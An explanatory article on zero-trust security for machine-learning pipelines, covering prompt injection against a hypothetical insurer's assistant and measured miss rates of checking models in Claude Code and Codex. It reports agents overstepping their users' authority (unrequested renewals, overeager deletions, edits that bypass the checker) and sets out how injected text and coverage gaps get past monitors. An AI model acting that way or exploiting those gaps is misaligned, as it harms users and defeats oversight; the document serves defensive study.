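# Zero-trust design for machine-learning pipelines: checking one model's output with another system and limiting data access

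## What zero trust means when a component is a model

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants no access by default and checks each request separately, on the assumption that an attacker already controls some part of the system. It began in office networks of laptops, user accounts and databases, and organisations now apply it to systems that include a machine-learning model. A model poses an unusual problem because it can have a valid identity and still produce output that an outsider has steered. The two main defences are to have an independent system check the model's output before anything acts on it, and to have the software around the model withhold data that the current request does not need.

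### Zero trust in ordinary networks

Older networks relied on a perimeter. A firewall kept strangers out, and anyone who got past it could reach a broad range of machines inside, so an attacker who broke in once could move sideways with little to stop him. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the weaknesses of this model in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, turned the idea into a reference design for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. Their seven tenets, slightly simplified, are these:

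1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs the same protection wherever it comes from. A place on the company's own network earns no trust.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. Policy decides access dynamically, from the requester's identity, the state of its device, its past behaviour and the circumstances of the request.
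5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (who is asking) and authorisation (what they may do) come before any access, and the system repeats them as the work goes on.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

Collecting as much information as possible is in tension with granting as little access as possible. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that stored traffic itself becomes a target for attackers.

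Two components put the tenets into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out the decision. When a program requests a record, the enforcement point holds the request and forwards it to the decision point, which evaluates the identity, the device and the policy, and logs its decision. If it allows the request, the decision point issues a credential for that session and signals the enforcement point to open the connection. The enforcement point then monitors the connection and can close it later.

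Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to airport security, where passengers go through a checkpoint and everyone beyond it is presumed equally trustworthy. The area beyond the checkpoint is an "implicit trust zone", and the designer's job is to make it as small as possible, since the checkpoint cannot enforce any rules there. A model that has passed its own identity check is already inside this zone, and so is everything it writes.

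### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Some of the rules underlying zero trust are much older. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One is least privilege, which means that each program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also shortens the list of programs to audit after something goes wrong. Another is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. It also makes the common practice of reusing an earlier approval to save time suspect, because the authority may have changed since.

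A system can check every access, as complete mediation requires, and still allow a harmful one. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

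Every access in this story was checked, and each check correctly found that the compiler had permission. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler holding authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which applied to a given write. A program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and authorises its use. A user who wanted debugging output would have had to supply a token for the destination file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had a token for it.

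### A pipeline with a model in it

A machine-learning pipeline begins with data sources such as web pages, licensed text, and a company's own records. Training on this data produces a file of numerical weights, which goes into a model store. An inference engine, the software and hardware that run a trained model on requests, loads the weights from the store. For each request, the engine assembles a context, which is all the text the model gets: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents that a retrieval system has looked up, and the results of any tools, such as a database query. The model then produces output, which may go to a person, a payment system, or another model.

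Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, regard poisoned training data as the main way for an attacker to plant hidden behaviour in a model. They cite work by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Such a backdoor has no effect until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the context. Zero trust, applied to a model's weights, means accepting that nobody may ever be certain the model is clean. One of the four defences that Banerjee and Aarne describe is based on this assumption and concentrates on catching bad behaviour in use.

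An attacker at the other end of the pipeline needs no access to training. For example, an insurer might use an assistant to handle customers' email. A customer writes that the company charged her twice for the £150 excess (the part of the bill she pays herself) on a windscreen claim. The assistant's model, which we call the working model, reads her email, looks up the claim in the claims database and proposes a refund, which a payment system pays.

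Now suppose another customer's email has instructions in white type below the signature for the assistant to refund £1,500 and paste other customers' recent claims into the reply. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads divert it from its user's task. It works because the engine puts the email into the same context as the insurer's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) describe a similar attack in their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In that attack, instructions hidden in a phishing email cause an agent that monitors the inbox to download malware. An agent here is a system built around a model that can plan and take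 actions through tools.

### Why a correct identity is not enough

The malicious email costs the insurer £1,500 and a batch of private records even though every check works correctly. The mail server confirms that the email came from a real customer's account. The assistant presents a valid certificate to the claims database, which confirms that the assistant may read claims. The payment system confirms that the assistant may issue refunds and that £1,500 is below its limit.

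The assistant is a confused deputy, and in one respect a worse one than Hardy's compiler, which received the user's file name separately from the program's code. The working model receives the insurer's instructions and the attacker's in a single block of text. Investigators may also have little evidence of an attack. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker manipulates a procurement agent into changing contracts and approving payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action.

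Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2020. They warned that an attacker might induce a software agent to perform a task that the attacker has no right to perform. They also noted that agents often face weaker authentication requirements than people do, such as an API key (in effect a password for programs) where a human would need two factors. Their tenets apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous or consumer-facing business, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on the public. The insurer therefore cannot bring the customer's email under zero trust and can only control what its own components do after reading it.

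Model developers now make the same argument. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from "misusing legitimate permissions". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a case with no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

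So the insurer needs to go beyond identity checks and also check what the assistant produces and limit what it can see. To check the output, the insurer can put a safeguard between the assistant and the payment system. This might be an ordinary program that compares the refund with the sum the customer paid, or a checking model, which is a separate model that judges the working model's output before it takes effect. OpenAI describes "guardian agents" in roughly this role. To limit data access, the insurer's software can give the assistant only the claim that the email concerns and check permissions on each data request, so that a hijacked assistant has no other customers' records to paste.

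Checking outputs and restricting data access cannot replace each other. In OpenAI's example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, approval before sending can stop a bad message, but it does not undo the agent's access to sensitive records or block every other way they might leak. Restricting data access does not prevent an inflated refund on the attacker's own claim. The two measures also conflict, because the checker must also see the claim to judge whether £150 is the right amount.

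### Whether checking an output counts as zero trust

A specialist in access control might object that "verify" means something different here. In NIST's design, verification applies to a subject requesting a resource, and the decision point checks the subject's credentials against records and the request against policy. A model's output is not a subject and has no credentials. Whether a refund is justified is a matter of judgement, and a checking model can only estimate the answer. A further objection comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, which nobody can do with a language model.

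*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that combine several language models, proposes treating every user input and model output as potentially malicious and subjecting each to "formal verification". Formal verification ordinarily means mathematically proving that something meets a precise specification, and no such specification exists for a reply to an upset policyholder.

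The objection is right about models that only write prose for somebody to read. Their output involves no resource or access request, so checking it is proofreading rather than zero trust. But the insurer's assistant also produces outputs such as "Refund £150 on this claim", which names an operation and a resource and comes from an identifiable subject. That output is an access request, and the NIST tenets cover it as written.

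Zero-trust access decisions can already use estimates as well as matching records. Rose and colleagues let policy draw on a requester's past behaviour and on measured deviations from its usual patterns. The decision point can treat a checking model's verdict as one more piece of fallible evidence. Rose and colleagues name false positives and false negatives as the biggest risk when automated tools enforce policy. For a checker of model output, the false-negative rate is the share of harmful outputs or actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks.

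That certainty does not carry over to a model's check, though, and designers who call an output "verified" may forget this. OpenAI sensibly distinguishes between policy, which can enforce a payment threshold, and a review model, which can flag ambiguity and recommend that a person take a look. An advisory check should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. The insurer's payment system should therefore keep its own ceiling on refunds, whatever the checking model's result.

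### What governments and developers recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend both restricting access and checking outputs. They advise organisations to give agents the minimum privileges for each task, issue credentials that expire when the job is done, and use a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request. To check outputs, they recommend "a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution", and redundant agents that validate one another's work. Several agents should agree before a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action should also need a person's approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need that approval. At the insurer, a second agent might suffice for a £150 refund, while a £15,000 settlement would go to a claims handler.

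The agencies offer no measurements of how well a second agent does this job, and parts of their guidance raise doubts about it. They warn that one compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" among its peers, and that downstream agents may accept another agent's fabrications as true. Requiring two approvals is an old idea that Saltzer and Schroeder called separation of privilege. They compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys, so that no single deception is enough. The protection depends on the approvals being independent. If all the agents that approve a refund have read the same poisoned email, requiring three approvals may be little safer than requiring one.

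The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out the insurer's assistant, which handles personal records and moves money.

Anthropic's framework makes no such exclusion in its summary and presents compliance advice for healthcare and finance. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions for each task, protection of an agent's memory against tampering, and controls on both inputs and outputs, in three tiers according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a commentary from the Agentic Mesh newsletter, praises these controls but argues that something still has to decide whether a particular action belongs to the task at hand. It proposes a short-lived "execution grant", which a separate program validates before running the operation. For the insurer, a grant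 might cover one refund on one claim, up to £150, for the next five minutes. The injected demand for £1,500 would then fail even if no model noticed it, provided the £150 limit came from the claims database and not from the email.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a hostile review of the white paper behind Anthropic's framework, calls the paper a commercial because it names no authors and cites no sources. The reviewer still considers the security content competent and thinks one idea is worth keeping, which is to ask whether a proposed control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. The distinction matters because software can keep trying when tedium would deter a person.

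The insurer's two measures perform very differently on this test. Suppose the checking model misses 5% of malicious refund requests and each attempt is independent. If an attacker sends sixty emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But other customers' claims cannot leak into a reply if they never entered the context, however many emails the attacker sends. The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because the insurer can block a sender after the first refusal and, as the reviewer observes, attackers who use models have to pay for them too.

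## How a second model checks an output before it takes effect

The 5% miss rate in the insurer's sixty-email calculation was an assumption. Most measured rates come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer and can do damage such as deleting a colleague's work or publishing a password. A coding agent proposes each step in a form that software can hold back, just as the insurer's assistant proposes a refund before the payment system pays it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a second model review steps that a person used to approve, and both published error rates.

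### From proposal to verdict

The software that carries out the working model's requests acts as the policy enforcement point. It holds each request until the policy decision point, made up of the checking model and any fixed rules, returns a verdict.

Fixed rules should run before the checking model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator can write deny rules, which block an action, and ask rules, which always require a person's approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the checking model as a second gate behind these rules, so a deny rule still blocks an action even if the checking model could be persuaded to allow it. The insurer's refund limit should be a deny rule.

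If no rule decides whether to allow an action, the software assembles a context for the checking model, which returns "allow" or "block". A gate "fails closed" if it blocks the action when the check times out, crashes or returns an unreadable answer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies an action when it cannot parse the checking model's reply, or when a separate safety filter blocks the checking request.

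A checker that fails closed, blocking any action it doesn't clearly approve, can look better than it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded the actions of three coding agents and resubmitted them to stronger checking models. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as the checking model, Claude Code missed 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, down from 10. But the new model had refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23.

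### After a refusal

The enforcement software returns a refusal to the working model in place of the tool's result, and the agent can then try something else. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the refusal includes the checking model's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Claude Code also returned reasons at first, but in most sessions it now returns only "Blocked by classifier". Reasons help an agent that has made an honest mistake, but they could also help a hijacked agent rephrase its request.

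When the checking model repeatedly refuses an agent's actions, the system can bring in a person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. It needs the session limit because any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit, since there was no user to ask, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the checking model reviews the retry and can refuse it again.

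These limits restrain an agent that keeps trying within one session. They would do little to stop the attacker who sends the insurer sixty emails if each email starts a new session and resets the count. The insurer would also need to count refusals by customer or by claim.

### Auto mode's three tiers and two stages

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as an alternative to approving every command by hand, which people tend to do without reading, or switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers:

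1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed by rule. On entering auto mode, the software suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the check.
2. Writing and editing files inside the project's folder also runs without a check. Checking each edit would slow down ordinary work, and the programmer can review the changes later through version control, the software that keeps a history of the code.
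3. Everything else goes to the checking model. This tier includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checking model handles a third-tier action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no with a single token (a word or part of one), under instructions to favour blocking. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the same model receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. The inference engine can reuse nearly all its processing from the first stage, so the second adds little computation beyond the reasoning. The gate blocks an action only if the model decides to block it in both stages.

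Part of the checking model's instructions is fixed, and customers can edit the rest: a description of the systems they trust, a list of things to block and a list of exceptions. At launch, the default block list had more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources, and bypassing review. The fixed part explains how to tell what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

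Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard and soft. No request from the user can override a hard rule, and the default hard rule forbids sending data to outsiders. A soft rule does not apply if the user has asked for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" (the project's stored code) does not. The insurer could divide its own rules the same way. A hard rule could forbid putting one customer's records in a reply to another, and a soft rule could forbid refunds larger than the excess unless a claims handler allows one for a particular claim.

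### What the checking model should receive

Auto mode's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot use it to get an action approved, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it earlier. It removes the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent complies. The checking model receives the agent's command but not the file. The command would send passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested, and that is enough to justify a block.

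Anthropic also tested other arrangements. When the checking model also saw the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than its user would approve. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen arrangement leaves out tool results, so if an agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the checking model cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

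The arrangement assumes that the user is honest, but the insurer cannot assume that of its customers. If the insurer copied auto mode exactly, the malicious customer's email would reach the checking model as a user message and count as authorisation for the £1,500 refund. The checking model should instead base authorisation on the insurer's own rules and the claim record. It can use the email as evidence of what the customer wants, but never as permission.

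In Anthropic's Claude Code, one agent can hand part of its task to another. The first agent's instruction then appears in the second agent's context where the user's message would be, so every delegated task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the second agent starts. When the second agent finishes, Claude Code also reviews that agent's full history and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

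By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer in Codex receives tool results, along with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and its tool calls. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks of its own but rarely does. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike et al., 2026) found that current checking models often perform better with less information.

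Where a checking model's information comes from may matter more than how much it receives. Since launching auto mode, Anthropic has given its checking model more to read, including the project's standing instructions to the agent. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there. The checking model gets both answers without their passing through the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes to such additions most of an improvement that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, measured in a two-week exercise. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Apollo had shown Anthropic some of those attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic never had, auto mode caught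 about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions: real tool calls by its own employees, overeager actions from real sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False positives on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
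|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which reasons about each action the first stage blocked, reduces the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000. Without it, the gate would often interrupt ordinary work. But the second stage can only increase the number of missed dangerous actions, because it releases some that the first stage caught and doesn't check those that the first stage let through.

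The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set may also be unrepresentative, because it contains only actions that an employee refused at the time or somebody flagged afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. The interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, at about 4% to 7%, but those cases were invented.

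For the insurer, the 5.7% is close to the 5% in the earlier calculation, and the 17% is much worse. At 17%, an agent that gets three attempts before a person steps in would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. They probably are not, since a checking model that blocks an action once is likely to block a similar one, so the true chance should be lower.

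In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

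Later figures are better but come from different tests. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In Anthropic's study comparing auto mode with human reviewers, auto mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

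The zero result for the Claude models is little evidence of how well the checking model works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every permission check off, which left almost nothing to catch. The OpenAI result is more informative. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer and its sandbox prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

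### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs in a sandbox, where the agent can write only to certain folders and has no network access by default. It can act within the sandbox without approval. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent reviews the request in place of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewer decides on individual requests and cannot enlarge the sandbox.

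*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

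Those figures measure convenience. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack: running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers added attacks that delete or tamper with data, the share caught fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated the harm as not serious enough to block, and that their own researchers often agreed.

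These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two products. OpenAI's 9.7% comes from invented cases, while Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real ones, too few to rule out a true rate of 9.7%. Red-teamers, whom developers ask to attack their systems, have got past such checkers, and OpenAI says it does not guarantee security.

In its own use of Codex, OpenAI supplements the reviewer with a network policy that permits expected destinations and blocks others, rules for particular commands, and logs that its security team can search (OpenAI, 2026). These controls matter because the reviewer never examines the 93% of actions that stay in the sandbox.

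### A test with ambiguous permissions

Exempting routine actions from review is safe only if those actions cannot cause harm. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests to Claude Code in auto mode. The requests were to delete old branches (parallel versions of the code), cancel jobs on a shared computer, restart services or delete stored files. For each kind of task, they varied how vague the request was, how many targets it could cover and how much was at stake. A request might name one job exactly, or mention only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers when some of those jobs belonged to other people. A fixed rule defined the permitted targets by ticket, owner and environment.

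The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-negative rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

The checking model never received 51 of the 115 actions that got through, because they were file edits inside the project's folder, which belong to the second tier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files as ordinary files in that folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it removed the file's entry from the list. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to avoid the check, since editing the list was the easiest way to do what the user had asked. Even a perfect checking model would have missed 36% of the unsafe actions, because 51 of the 142 never reached it.

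The checking model also did badly on the actions it did receive. It allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the apparent size of an action without working out whether the user had authorised the target. It tended to allow the deletion of a single named branch belonging to somebody else, but was more likely to block a command with several targets. When the stakes were higher, it missed somewhat fewer unsafe actions (74.7% against 88.1%) but blocked nearly four times the share of safe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no permission checks.

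Ji and colleagues designed the test to be hard, and say the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, which describes real overeager actions. They used one agent model in an artificial environment, where missing commands led the agent to edit files more often than it would in a normal workplace. Another model judged which actions were unsafe, though a human annotator agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The finding about coverage still holds, because Claude Code exempts these edits by design. It now sends edits of certain protected files to the checking model, but other edits in the project folder still run unchecked.

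The insurer can have the same gap. Suppose every refund must pass the checking model, but the assistant can update customer records freely and the payment system reads refund amounts from those records. The assistant can then cause a £1,500 payment by editing a number, without triggering the check. The check should therefore run at the payment system, because every payment goes through it.

### Stating what the user has authorised

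The 128 requests may have been unfair, because if the user never said whose jobs the agent may cancel, neither the agent nor the checking model could know the rule that Ji and colleagues applied. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues ran the same requests in November 2026 through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and through Qwen Code, a third coding agent. Claude Code's checking model approved 54% of the unauthorised actions that reached it, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Statistically, the checking models were no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

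The objection was largely right about the cause. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the scope of the permission, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user and to one named project. They resubmitted the same recorded actions with and without that sentence.

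| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a checker stricter or more lenient normally reduces one and increases the other, as happens between auto mode's two stages. The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 unauthorised actions and vary between runs. Under the original requests, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of those actions in three runs.

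Stronger checking models did not make up for the missing sentence. With a more capable model, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models were better both at spotting risk and at recognising what the user intended. Even a very capable model cannot apply a rule it has not been given, so the two results are compatible if the test cases used by Trębacz and colleagues contained enough evidence of the user's intention.

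Extra information about the targets helped only when the scope was clear. Yang and colleagues ran ten checking set-ups on the same actions. With the original requests, the average miss rate was 58% with the basic information and 62% with tool outputs added. With the scope stated, it was 9% without tool outputs and 2% with them. For example, if an agent cancels job 4812, a checking model cannot apply the rule that the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs without information about who owns that job. For such cancellations, stating the rule alone left the miss rate at 60%, and adding the tool outputs reduced it to 4%.

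This result counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results but does not refute it, because Yang and colleagues had no attackers planting text in the tool outputs, which is the danger Anthropic wants to avoid. A designer can meet both concerns by having trusted software look up the relevant facts and pass only those to the checking model. Claude Code allows customers to attach such notes. At the insurer, a small program could report that the system charged this customer £150 twice on the claim and has refunded nothing. The checking model could then judge the refund without reading the email.

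Some errors remained even with clear rules and full information. Codex rates each request for both authorisation and risk. When the scope was stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An insurer that followed the same logic would pay small refunds that nobody had authorised. If a lack of authorisation is meant to be decisive, the gate's final rule has to block any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk.

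The scope sentences came from the benchmark's own answer key, so they were complete and correct. Nobody has tested what happens with the partial or mistaken rules that a real organisation would write. Clear rules may still help the working model more than the checker. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), by Ji and several of the same colleagues, coding agents given deliberately incomplete instructions crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They mostly guessed what the user meant, and seldom stopped or failed at the task.

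### Running the action before judging it

A checking model may not be able to tell what a command does by reading it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out a project's temporary files and rebuilds the project. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command text removes only temporary files in one folder but removes the source code and its entire history in another.

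A system called Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. It reduces the record to a report of a few kilobytes that lists the files the command changed, any secrets it read, and any attempt to connect to the outside. The checking model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the command's output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

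Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, harm resulted in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, harm resulted in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Each of these 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same files, request and command, differing only in the tool's code. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, while systems that judged the text tended to block both versions. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm but not false blocking, so observing the actual effects made a difference.

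Auto mode was one of the six, but Wu and colleagues ran its checker on an OpenAI model, so its result does not describe the product Anthropic sells. The method can undo changes inside the workspace but not a sent email or a payment that has reached a bank, which is why Caper keeps the network off. The insurer could use the idea only if its payment system had a trial mode that reported the recipient, the amount and the new balance without moving money.

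### Filters on generated text

Some outputs are only text, and the harm lies in what a reader could learn from them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a filter meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It required 23% more computing power.

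*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the earlier design that judges the reply together with the prompt, because a reply can look innocent without the question. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

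More context helped the text filter, whereas auto mode's checking model did better with less. The meaning of a reply can depend on the question, so a text filter needs to see both. But a command deletes the same files whatever the agent wrote to justify it, so the justification gives the checking model no useful information and could mislead it.

Using a larger model to read both sides of the conversation increased the filter's compute by half, so Cunningham and colleagues reduced it with a cascade like auto mode's. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total in one version, to a better model. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the working model has already computed while writing its reply. This system uses one-fortieth as much compute as the version without a cascade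 and flags 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a single method that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The filter runs while the model is still writing and can cut a reply off partway, but a chat user may already have read the beginning. The insurer can avoid this problem with email by holding the whole reply until the check has finished. Zero trust also calls for caution about the probe, because it depends on the internal workings of the model under suspicion, and a fault in that model could affect the probe as well. Cunningham and colleagues do not use the probe alone to refuse anything. Their second stage combines it with a separate model, and they found that the two together did better than either alone.

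## Why two models can make the same mistake

A second check adds protection only by catching what the first one misses. Cunningham and colleagues' two classifiers complemented each other, but other pairs of checks may miss mostly the same cases, and knowing each check's separate miss rate isn't enough to tell whether they do. Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program.

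### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming runs several separately written versions of a program on the same input and takes the majority answer. It relies on the assumption that programmers working separately make different mistakes. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used another pair for signalling and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed.

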